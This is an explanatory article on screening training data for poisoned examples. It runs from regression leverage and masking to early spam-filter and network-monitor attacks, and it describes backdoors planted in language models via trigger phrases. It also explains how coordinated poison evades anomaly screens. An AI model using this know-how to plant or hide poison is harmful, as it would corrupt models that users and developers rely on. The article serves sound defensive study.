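# Screening training data for anomalies to keep poisoned examples out of a model

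## What poisoned training data is, and how a screen tries to catch it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Those examples are the poison. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's code or the developer's computers, because much of the training data comes from strangers, such as users who mark emails as spam, customers who write reviews, and anyone who publishes a web page. One common defence is to score every example before training for how well it fits with the rest, and discard the ones that fit poorly. Researchers call this data sanitization, and a procedure that does it is a screen.

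Getting poison into a dataset can be easy. If a system learns from its users, an attacker may need only a user account, as *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out. Web data is scarcely harder to poison. Large image collections often circulate as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on the list when they expire. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that 60 dollars' worth of these domains would be enough to poison 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections. Wikipedia is also exposed, because its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order and a vandal can time an edit to land just before the copy.

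Some people already poison training data, or try to. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who attached an antisemitic label to pictures of wheeled ovens to corrupt Google's image search. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* described an online movement that wants to feed future chatbots bad material to make them less useful. Futurism reported that one such project, Poison Fountain, aims to trick technology companies' web crawlers into collecting corrupted text.

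### What attackers want

The activists want to make the model worse at everything, which is the crudest of the three aims. Researchers call such attacks indiscriminate attacks, or availability attacks. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier. The poison shifts the boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs, so the classifier starts to confuse the two in general.

A targeted attack changes a model's output only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker might want a fake-news detector to label every article from one website as genuine while judging articles from other sites as before.

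The remaining aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A street-sign classifier with a backdoor reads stop signs correctly unless one carries a certain small pattern, which makes it report a speed limit. Microsoft describes a backdoor in a language model as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and ordinary text otherwise. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss a more serious consequence, that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents, models that write and run software, to execute an attacker's code.

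How visible the damage is to a defender depends on the attacker's aim. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance measures because they degrade the model so much. Those measures miss a backdoor because routine tests don't happen to include the trigger, which is a large part of why searching the training data is appealing. Searching the data also lets a defender intervene at the earliest stage. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences into those that act before, during and after training, and the later ones need access to the model's internals.

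### The four steps of a screen

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the procedure in a general form that covers very different detectors. If the model to protect is a spam filter, each training email is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers, such as word counts, and y is the label, spam or not spam. The pool contains both clean emails and poison. The poison budget is the amount of poison the attacker can add, written ε when it is a fraction of the clean data.

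1. Fit a description of normal data. A simple description is the centroid of each class, μ_y: the average of all the emails that carry label y.
2. Score each example. With centroids, the score is the distance from an email to the centre of its own class, s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖.
3. Set a threshold τ. The defender usually picks it by the share of data to give up, for instance the most distant 5% of each class.
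4. Train on what remains, that is, on the examples with s(x, y) < τ.

The distance in step 2 is an anomaly score, which is high for unusual examples. Reversing its sign gives a typicality score, which measures how well an example fits the bulk of the data. Other screens follow the same four steps but use a different score, such as the distance to an email's nearest neighbours.

This recipe has two weaknesses. The defender does not know which emails are poison, so step 1 averages over all of them, and the attacker can influence what counts as normal. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish such data-dependent screens from fixed ones, which use a rule that poisoned data cannot change, such as admitting only documents made up of words from an approved list. But to write a fixed rule, someone has to know what normal data looks like before seeing the data. The second weakness is the threshold, because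 a screen that always discards the top 5% will discard 5% of a perfectly clean dataset too.

Screens also differ in what the defender needs before scoring can start. Distances to centroids or neighbours can be computed from the data alone, but a second family of scores needs a model that has already trained on that data. In the simplest version, the defender trains a model once on everything, poison included, and throws out the examples with the highest loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The extra training run takes little compute for a spam filter and a great deal for a large language model. The method is also somewhat circular, because the model that does the scoring has learned from the poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a filter that ranks examples of paired images and text before the target model trains on them. It contrasts this with an earlier filter, BYE, which requires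 the defender to first fine-tune the target model (train it further) on the suspect data and then group the examples by how the model distributes its attention.

### Why harmful data should stand out

Koh and colleagues reason that poison resembling the clean data should barely change the model, so an attacker who wants an effect has to use examples that look different. A defender who discards examples that look too different therefore limits the attacker's options. Cinà and colleagues make the stronger claim that poison must differ from the other training points to have any impact at all. NIST gives the same insight as the basis of data sanitization. In May 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance to industry on securing the data behind AI systems. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), that guidance proposes anomaly detection to find outliers in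 training data.

Part of this argument is close to a truism. If an attacker drew poison from exactly the distribution that produced the clean data, the model would simply get slightly more clean data. But the argument also assumes that whatever makes poison effective shows up in the score, which is much less safe. A centroid screen measures only an example's distance from the average. The model responds to every feature of the input and to the label, so an example can lie at an ordinary distance from the average but in a harmful direction.

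The argument also assumes that what holds for one example holds for many. A single near-normal example does little, but attackers rarely stop at one. Several hundred that push the model in the same direction can add up, even if each gets an unremarkable anomaly score. Koh and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors suit oddities that arise independently, such as measurement noise, whereas an attacker can coordinate the placement of all the poison. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that most training-stage defences remain largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically benign.

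The word "unusual" can refer to three different quantities. Typicality is how well an example fits the bulk of the data. Leverage, a term from regression, is how strongly an example can pull the fit because of where its input lies, regardless of its label. Influence is how much the trained model changes when the defender adds or removes the example.

A model might predict house prices from floor area by fitting a straight line to data in which nearly all the houses measure between 80 and 120 square metres. A house of 600 square metres is atypical, and it has high leverage because its floor area is so far from the others that the line will pass close to its price, whatever that price is. If the price continues the trend of the smaller houses, deleting the house barely moves the line, so its influence is small. If the price is one euro, its influence is enormous. A house of 120 square metres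 priced 10% below the trend is typical and has little leverage or influence. But five hundred listings like it, in a dataset of a few thousand, will tilt the line, and a reader who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The defender cares about each example's influence on the model. Measuring that exactly means training the model with and without each example, which is rarely practical, so many screens use typicality as a substitute. Such a screen can flag a harmless example, like the large house, or miss harmful ones, like the five hundred listings. An attacker can cause the second kind of error on purpose.

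### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A screen's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Both rise as the defender discards more, so neither means much without the other. The invented counts below illustrate one screen at three thresholds, on a pool of 10,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones (ε = 2%).

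| Share of the pool discarded | Poison removed | Poison left in | Clean examples removed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 140 | 42 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 120 | 80 | 390 | 60% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 1,860 | 90% | 18.6% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the detection rate triples, while the loss of clean data grows more than fortyfold. At the strictest setting, over nine in ten of the discarded examples are clean. This happens with any screen whose scores for clean and poisoned examples overlap, because clean examples are so much more numerous.

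Real screens can do far worse than the invented one. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on a fine-tuning dataset, with the threshold set to flag 2% of the examples, matching the fraction of poison in the original mixture. Most configurations flagged only clean examples. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because a defender in practice does not know the fraction of poison and has to guess the threshold.

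Whether a given detection rate is good enough depends on how much poison the attack needs. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant their gibberish backdoor in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. The poisoned documents ended in strings of random tokens, so a screen would have had something to detect. If a screen removes 90% of the poison, an attacker who plants 250 documents is left with 25 and probably fails, but planting 2,500 would leave 250 and still take up only about 0.0016% of the largest model's training data. When success depends on the number of poisoned documents and the attacker can write as many as they like,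 a fixed detection rate forces the attacker to write more but doesn't rule out the attack.

### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see, and gray-box attackers fall in between. For screening, knowledge of the screen itself matters most. An adaptive attacker knows the screen and designs the poison to pass it.

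Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of both the defender's algorithm and the clean data. They concede that this may seem generous, but they give two reasons for it. Relying on secrecy is widely considered poor security practice, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and a determined attacker can often work out the necessary details from outside. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher to stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A typical screen has no key, and the closest equivalent is the clean data, much of which is public when a model learns from the public web.

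There is also a practical reason, which concerns how researchers test screens. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the screens in their study, but many published attacks did not take defences into account. A screen that stops an attacker who doesn't know about it may only give its owner a false sense of security.

Worst-case assumptions about attackers can go too far. Cinà and colleagues complain that some published attacks require control of almost the whole training set, or exact knowledge of the inputs the model will later receive. Few real attackers have either. An attacker can learn how the screen works much more easily, because the standard detectors are published and the attacker can use them to test poisoned examples before release.

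## Leverage and hidden outliers in regression, 1977–1990

Statisticians worked out how one example can dominate a fit decades before anyone studied poisoned training data. The outliers they dealt with were accidental, caused by typing errors, faulty instruments or specimens of the wrong kind. They usually used linear regression by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals (a residual is the observed value minus the fitted one). Leverage and influence have exact formulas for this model, and those formulas also explain how several outliers can make each other look normal.

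In a small invented example, nine clean points have x = 1, 2, …, 9 and y = x, so the fitted line has slope 1 and passes through all of them. Adding a single point at (20, 0) lowers the slope to −0.03. The line is then almost flat, although nine of the ten points still lie on the old one.

### Leverage and distance from the average

Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example and a 1 in each row for the intercept, and let y be the column of labels. Least squares gives the coefficients b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the fitted values are

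ŷ = Xb = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

H is called the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y, a name that Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit to the statistician John Tukey. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the labels. The weight that an example's own label gets in its own fitted value is the diagonal entry of H, and this is the example's leverage:

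h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

With one input variable, this reduces to h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xₖ − x̄)², where n is the number of examples and x̄ is the average of their x values. For the point at x = 20, h = 1/10 + 13.5²/262.5 = 0.794. The fitted line's height there is therefore 79.4% of the point's own label (0) plus 20.6% of the value the other nine points would have predicted (20), or 4.1.

Leverage always lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the examples add up to p, the number of coefficients. The average over n examples is therefore p/n, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest examining any point with more than twice the average leverage. In the example, p = 2 and n = 10, so the cutoff is 0.4, and the leverage of the point at 20 is far above it.

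The formula for h contains the inputs but no labels. The standard measure of how far an input lies from the others is the Mahalanobis distance,

MD = √((x − x̄)ᵀC⁻¹(x − x̄)),

where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. With one variable, it is simply the number of standard deviations between x and the average. With several, it also takes account of how the variables move together. A person 1.90 metres tall is not remarkable, and neither is one who weighs 50 kilograms, but someone who is both has a large Mahalanobis distance.

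In a model with an intercept, the two quantities carry the same information. SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance*, a page of statistical software documentation, gives the relation that Rousseeuw and van Zomeren reported in 1990:

h = MD²/(n − 1) + 1/n.

The formula comes from splitting H into a part for the intercept, which contributes 1/n to every example's leverage, and a part for the inputs measured from their averages. The second part contains the inverse of (n − 1)C, so it contributes MD²/(n − 1). A typicality score based on Mahalanobis distance is therefore a leverage score on a different scale. The point at x = 20, for example, lies 2.5 standard deviations from the average of all ten, so its leverage is 2.5²/9 + 1/10, which is again about 0.79.

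Hoaglin and Welsch illustrate leverage with several variables by predicting the strength of ten wooden beams from their specific gravity and moisture content. Light beams in this set tend to be moist, but beam 4 is light and dry. This combination gives it the highest leverage, 0.604, just above the cutoff of 0.6. Checking each variable separately would not have picked it out, because it is neither the lightest beam nor the driest.

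### Influence takes leverage and a residual

A tenth point at (20, 20) would be like the very large house whose price follows the trend. Its leverage would still be 0.79, and the slope would still be 1.

Residuals alone are not a reliable guide either. With (20, 0) in the data, the flat line misses that point by 4.1 and the clean point (9, 9) by 4.6. A defender who removed the point with the largest residual would discard (9, 9) and keep the bad point, because a point that pulls the line towards itself shrinks its own residual.

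Dividing by 1 − h corrects for the drag. Deleting an example changes the coefficients by exactly

b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where b₍₋ᵢ₎ is the fit without example i and rᵢ is its residual. For (20, 0) the last factor is −4.1/0.206 = −20, which is how far the point really lies from the line through the other nine.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned this change into a single number, now known as Cook's distance:

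D = (t²/p) · h/(1 − h), with t = r/(s√(1 − h)).

Here t is the residual in units of its own standard error and s² is the residual variance. One factor measures how badly the point fits, and the other measures how much weight it has. Cook's opening example is four imaginary points that have the same influence, although t ranges from 1 to 5.2 and leverage from 0.9 down to 0.25. He judged the size of D by comparing it with the confidence region for the coefficients, and he wanted the fit to stay well within the 10% region when any one point is deleted. Deleting the point at (20, 0), which has D = 15.4, moves the fit outside the 99% region. No clean point has a D above 0.23.

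In real data, a different observation can rank first on each of the three quantities. Cook found that 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, was the most influential year in a set of American economic figures for 1947 to 1962. But 1956 had the largest t and 1962 had the highest leverage, so someone who checked only the top year on each of those two measures would have missed 1951.

The same idea carries over to any model that minimises an average loss R(θ) over its parameters θ. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, take the formula from a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg. Give an example z slightly more weight, and the fitted parameters θ̂ move at the rate

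I(z) = −[∇²R(θ̂)]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where L is the loss on that one example. Removing z then changes the parameters by roughly −I(z)/n, with no need to train again. The gradient ∇L plays the part of the residual, since it is large when the model fits z badly. The inverse of the curvature ∇²R plays the part of leverage, since it is large in directions where the other examples put up little resistance. The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model trained to its exact minimum, conditions that neural networks don't meet.

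Even in plain regression the formula is an approximation, because it leaves out the division by 1 − h. This omission matters most for the points a defender most wants to catch. The formula predicts that deleting (20, 0) will raise the slope by 0.21, but the true increase is 1.03. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which adding one point at x = y = 1,000,000 to 1,000 points with a downward trend reversed the slope. The outlier pulled the line almost exactly through itself, so the influence formula ranked an ordinary point as the most influential. Computing the exact effect of each deletion identified the outlier.

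### Outliers that hide one another

Exact deletion stops working when there is more than one outlier, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose the attacker adds (20, 0) three times. The slope falls further, to −0.19, but each copy now has a leverage of only 0.31. The cutoff for twelve points is 0.33, so all three pass.

Moving the copies further out would not expose them. Dalhousie University's *Leverage*, a set of lecture notes, proves that when r examples share the same input, none of them can have a leverage above 1/r. Each of the three copies therefore has a leverage of at most one third, the cutoff for twelve points, whether they sit at x = 20 or at x = 20 million. In general, the 2p/n rule cannot flag r identical inputs once r reaches n/(2p). For a model with 100 coefficients and 10,000 examples, that takes 50 copies, or half a percent of the data.

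The Mahalanobis distance fails for the same reason. Measured against the nine clean points, x = 20 is 5.5 standard deviations from the average. But including the copies raises the average from 5 to 8.75 and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 7.2, so x = 20 is then only 1.6 standard deviations away.

Cook's distance does even worse here. Each copy gets 0.08, below the 0.27 of the clean point (1, 1), because deleting one copy leaves two others that keep the fitted line close to where it was. Deleting each copy on its own raises the slope by amounts that total 0.14, while deleting all three together raises it by 1.19. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the same pattern in machine learning generally, where a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects.

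An obvious response is to delete the worst point, refit and repeat. With Cook's distance as the score, this removes (1, 1) and then (2, 2), which are both clean. Huang and colleagues had more success with a version that deletes whichever point does most to reverse the sign of the slope. They mixed 1,000 points on a downward trend with a distant clump of ten, enough to turn the overall slope positive. Methods that added up individual effects chose some points from the clump and some from the bulk, and wrongly indicated that no ten deletions could change the sign. Deleting one point at a time picked out exactly the ten. It was the only method that passed all their tests, though these used natural arrangements of data. Huang and colleagues also give artificial arrangements that defeat it, and an attacker could build these.

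### A harmful point with an ordinary input

If the attacker puts the tenth point at (9, 0), it has the same input as the clean point (9, 9). Both points have a leverage of 0.27, and no score computed from inputs alone can distinguish them. The tenth point still lowers the fitted slope from 1 to 0.56.

This is much less damage than the point at x = 20 did, so forcing an attacker to use typical inputs limits the harm each point can do. But five copies of (9, 0) bring the slope to −0.04, about where one copy of (20, 0) left it, and by then Cook's distance no longer works either.

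| Points added to the clean nine | Slope | Leverage of each | Cutoff 2p/n | Cook's distance of each | Highest Cook's distance of a clean point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at (20, 0) | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 15.4 | 0.23 |
| Three at (20, 0) | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| One at (9, 0) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Five at (9, 0) | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

A single bad point stands out in Cook's distance whether or not its input is unusual, but a group of copies of a bad point doesn't show up in any of the columns.

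### Measuring distance from the majority

Masking happens because outliers affect the average and spread used to detect them. In *Unmasking Multivariate Outliers and Leverage Points*, Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) proposed computing distances from estimates of both that a minority of outliers cannot move very far.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, explain the one-variable case with five measurements of a length. Four are close to 6.3, and the fifth was mistyped as 63.1. The mistyped value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. No point in a set of five can be further away than that, because the standard deviation grows as the point moves away. Rousseeuw and Hubert replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the points' distances from their median, multiplied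 by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The mistyped value is 1,277.5 MADs from the median, and the usual cutoff is 2.5.

With three copies of (20, 0) added to the nine points, the median of x is 6.5 and the MAD is 4.4. Each copy lies 3.0 MADs from the median, and no clean point lies more than 1.2 MADs from it. The defender can find all three copies without knowing in advance how many there are.

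With several variables, the defender needs a robust average and a robust covariance matrix. A common choice is the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the most compact subset containing a set share of the data, usually between half and three quarters. The defender then uses that subset's average and covariance to measure how far each point lies from the center. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) applies this method to a set of wines with 13 measurements each. The robust distances clearly reveal seven outlying wines that the classical distances miss.

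Robust distances also flag more good points as outliers, an error called swamping. Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011), in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, point out that the usual practice tests every example separately at a level of around 2.5%, so it flags at least one outlier in most datasets of realistic size, even clean ones. The usual cutoffs also rest on an approximation that can be very poor, especially in many dimensions, which adds further false alarms.

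### Four kinds of point

A robust distance still depends only on the inputs, so it can't detect (9, 0). To detect such points, Rousseeuw and van Zomeren added a robust residual. One way to get it is least trimmed squares, which chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the smallest squared residuals, for example the smallest half. On the nine points plus three copies of (20, 0), it recovers y = x exactly and leaves each copy with a residual of −20.

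Plotting the residual against the distance sorts the data into four kinds:

| Kind | Input | Residual from the robust line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular observation | ordinary | small | (5, 5) |
| Vertical outlier | ordinary | large | (9, 0) |
| Good leverage point | unusual | small | (20, 20) |
| Bad leverage point | unusual | large | (20, 0) |

A screen that scores only inputs gets two of these wrong, since it keeps the vertical outlier and discards the good leverage point. The second error matters because distant points determine a slope far more precisely than crowded ones. The slope's standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of Σ(x − x̄)², and that sum is 262.5 with a point at x = 20 and 60 without it. If the labels contained some noise, discarding (20, 20) would more than double the standard error.

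Even bad leverage points need not be errors. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars in a cluster against their surface temperature. Most of the stars follow an upward trend, but four giants pull the least-squares line into a downward slope, and their residuals from it are no larger than those of some ordinary stars. The robust line follows the majority and exposes the giants, which were measured correctly but are a different type of star. The plot alone can't distinguish them from four faulty readings. Rousseeuw and Hubert therefore treat a flag as the start of an investigation, and Hoaglin and Welsch warned in 1978 against discarding observations automatically. A screen on a large training set has to discard examples automatically, because no one can investigate every flagged example.

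### Why tight clusters remain hard

In principle, the median and the MAD can withstand contamination of almost 50%, so a smaller share of outliers cannot shift them arbitrarily far. But even a limited shift may be enough to hide the outliers. With a fourth copy of (20, 0), the median of x rises to 7 and the MAD to 5.9, and the copies' score drops to 2.2, below the cutoff. The robust distance now misses all four bad points, which make up 31% of the data. At x = 40, the four would have scored 5.6, above the cutoff. Least trimmed squares still exposes them here through their residuals, but that relies on their labels being wrong.

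Outliers are difficult to detect when they are close together and only moderately far from the rest of the data, a pattern that an attacker can create on purpose. Detection gets harder as the number of variables grows. Juan and Prieto's *Using Angles to Identify Concentrated Multivariate Outliers* (2001) tested four robust programs on simulated data in which 10% of the points formed a tight cluster at a moderate distance. In 5 dimensions, the programs found the whole cluster in 98 to 100 of 100 trials. In 10 dimensions, they found it in 16 to 77 trials, and in 20 dimensions, no program found it in more than 2.

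Searching for a compact majority causes part of the problem. A tight cluster of outliers takes up almost no room, so a subset that includes it stretches in only one direction and can leave out the clean points furthest out in all the others. That subset may well be more compact than any made only of clean points, in which case the outliers again help define what counts as normal. In 20 dimensions, doubling the cluster's distance fixed one of the four programs completely but left the other three with 13 successes or fewer. Juan and Prieto propose looking at angles as well, because clustered outliers all lie in nearly the same direction from the centre. In one of their samples, with 180 clean points and 20 outliers, all four programs missed every outlier, and two would have flagged many clean points instead.

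## The first screens against attackers: spam filters and network monitors, 2006–2012

Unlike the statisticians, who dealt with accidental outliers, computer-security researchers from the mid-2000s studied outliers that an opponent had placed on purpose. They worked on spam filters and network monitors, which keep retraining on whatever data arrives.

Most learning methods assume that examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that this distribution stays the same once the model is in use (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011). An attacker can break the first assumption by coordinating examples with one another, and the second by sending one kind of data during training and another afterwards. For example, someone who plans to flood a network next week can send heavy traffic this week to make it look routine.

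An early taxonomy, published by Barreno and colleagues in 2006, sorts attacks by three properties. The first is whether an attack changes the training data (causative) or only probes a finished model (exploratory), so all poisoning is causative. The second is whether it gets bad inputs accepted, such as spam (an integrity attack), or good inputs rejected (an availability attack). The third is whether it targets a few inputs or is indiscriminate. An availability attack can therefore be narrow, as when a contractor tries to get a rival's bid, and no other email, sent to the customer's spam folder.

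### Poisoning a spam filter with ordinary words

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1. When half the training emails are spam, a word's score is roughly the fraction of emails containing it that are spam. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole email. It labels the email legitimate if that score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

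The attacker in this study could write any text in the body of an email but could not choose the headers. The filter always learned the attack emails as spam, so their labels were correct. The poison was in the text, which consisted of tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training, the filter counted each of those words as evidence of spam when it appeared in a legitimate email.

Most of the damage comes from rare words. In a hypothetical mailbox with 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, a word found in five legitimate emails and no spam has a raw spam score of 0. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.95. If those emails also contain a common word, found in 2,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, its score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in tomorrow's mail, but an email will quite probably contain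 several rare words, as Huang and colleagues point out in their 2011 overview.

Nelson's group tested the attack on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. These attack emails used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. Using an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in emails.

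The emails in the Usenet attack used ordinary words but were unusually long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so each was some 300 times as long as an average original email. A crude screen on length would have caught them. Nelson and colleagues say that an attacker could adjust the emails to pass checks on size or word distribution, but the researchers chose not to pursue that arms race.

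A second attack needed far fewer words because it targeted a single future email. An attacker who could guess some of that email's content, such as the names of a competitor's products and staff, only had to include those words in the attack emails. With 300 attack emails added to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words changed its classification in 60% of cases.

### Testing each email by what it does to the filter

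Nelson's group also proposed a screen, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which ignores how unusual an email looks and measures what it does to the filter. It resembles Cook's deletion test in reverse, adding one example and watching for harm:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the training pool, and another 50 for validation.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
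3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the validation emails.
4. Repeat with five random draws, average the result, and discard the candidate if the harm is large.

This works because the training sets are tiny. One email among 21 can change a filter a lot, while one among 10,000 barely affects it. Small samples also offer some protection against masking, in which other poison in the training set hides the candidate's effect. If 1% of the pool is poison, about 82% of random 20-email samples contain none, but if 10% is poison, only about 12% are clean.

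In the first test, RONI caught every dictionary email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Training on a dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in each validation set. The most harmful ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. A simple threshold could therefore separate the two groups, although the test was small.

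Screening also made the filter less accurate on legitimate mail. According to the 2011 overview by Huang and colleagues, a filter trained on 1,000 unscreened messages correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. After RONI screened the training messages, the filter correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail and 87% of spam. Huang and colleagues call this a minor impact, but the error rate on legitimate mail rose from 2% to 5%, and for many users losing a legitimate message is worse than receiving an extra advertisement.

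RONI could not distinguish the targeted attack emails from ordinary spam. They were meant to make the filter block one email that had not arrived yet, and nothing in the validation sets resembled that email closely enough to reveal the harm. Any screen that measures influence has this weakness against targeted attacks, because it can only test on data the defender has, which does not include the inputs the attacker is targeting.

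The amount of computation also limits where a defender can use the method. Even if all candidates share the same five random draws, each one needs five extra training runs, or 50,000 for a pool of 10,000. These runs are quick for SpamBayes, which trains on 20 emails by counting words, but a model that learns nothing useful from 20 examples would need far more data in each run.

Nelson's group also tried leaving the poisoned emails in the training data and adjusting the filter's two cutoffs to compensate. Legitimate mail then stopped landing in the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training emails were poisoned.

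### Letting slices of time vote

The problem is more direct for network monitors, because the model that needs protecting is itself an anomaly detector. It learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal, and millions of packets are too many to label by hand to prevent this.

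Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), relied on the fact that most attacks are brief. They cut 300 hours of real traffic into three-hour slices and trained a separate small detector, a micro-model, on each. Every micro-model voted on every packet in another 100 hours of traffic, and a packet's score was the share of votes calling it abnormal. They removed packets that scored above a threshold and trained the final detector on the rest. A micro-model whose slice contained an attack would classify that attack as normal, but the others would outvote it, much as a few extreme values have little effect on a median.

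If an attack has poisoned a share N of the micro-models and all the others flag it, its score in the vote is 1 − N, so the screen removes it only when 1 − N > V. With V = 0.35, more than 35% of the slices must be free of the attack for the screen to remove it.

When trained on raw traffic from three hosts, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets in the test data. When trained on screened traffic, it caught all of them, and its false alarms stayed between 0.10% and 0.34% of packets. A second detector, Payl, improved less. The share of attack packets it caught on the three hosts rose from 0%, 40% and 64% to 77%, 61% and 87%, and its false alarms increased on two of them. These figures are favourable because Cretu and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best detection, and because the attacks were all of one type, aimed at web forum software. On the busiest host,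 a false-alarm rate of 0.10% still meant nearly 800 false alarms, compared with 99 real attack packets.

The vote can fail when an attack lasts long enough to appear in every slice. When the researchers put one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used for the final detector, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. But the vote worked in another test, where they planted 20 samples of disguised attack code in every slice, each scrambled differently by a purpose-built program. All the micro-models rejected 100 new samples, because no slice contained enough of any one pattern for a model to learn it as normal.

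To counter the long-running attack, Cretu's group proposed that each site build a model of the traffic it has thrown out and share it with other sites. A site whose whole history is poisoned can then use models from sites that were not poisoned. In tests with one poisoned host and two clean ones, this brought detection from about half back to 100%. The quick version, which subtracts one model from another, took under half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled false alarms, because traffic that is abnormal at one site may be legitimate at another. Rechecking the training packets individually avoided this increase but took between 11 and 33 minutes. Sharing also lets a dishonest partner make other sites discard good traffic, a threat the group left for later work.

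### Poisoning a monitor a little at a time

Some monitors analyze traffic volumes instead of packets. One method covers all the links of a backbone network at once and uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic on dozens of links rises and falls together, so a few directions describe nearly all of it. The monitor raises an alarm when a measurement lies too far from the space those directions span.

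A PCA-based monitor models normal traffic using the directions in which traffic varies most, so an attacker can change the model by adding variance. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, simulated an attacker who plans to flood one route through the network and adds irregular junk traffic, or chaff, along it the week before. The added variance turns one of the monitor's directions towards that route, much as an outlier pulls a regression line towards itself. The flood then fits the monitor's model of normal traffic.

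They tested this on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs and 54 monitored links. Each training example is a five-minute reading of the whole network, so an attacker can't insert extra examples, and the poisoning is measured by how much traffic the attacker adds. On clean data the monitor missed 4% of floods. Adding 4% to the average traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The more effective method added the most traffic when the network was already busy, which only required the attacker to see the volume at one compromised hub. Giving the monitor more principal components did not help.

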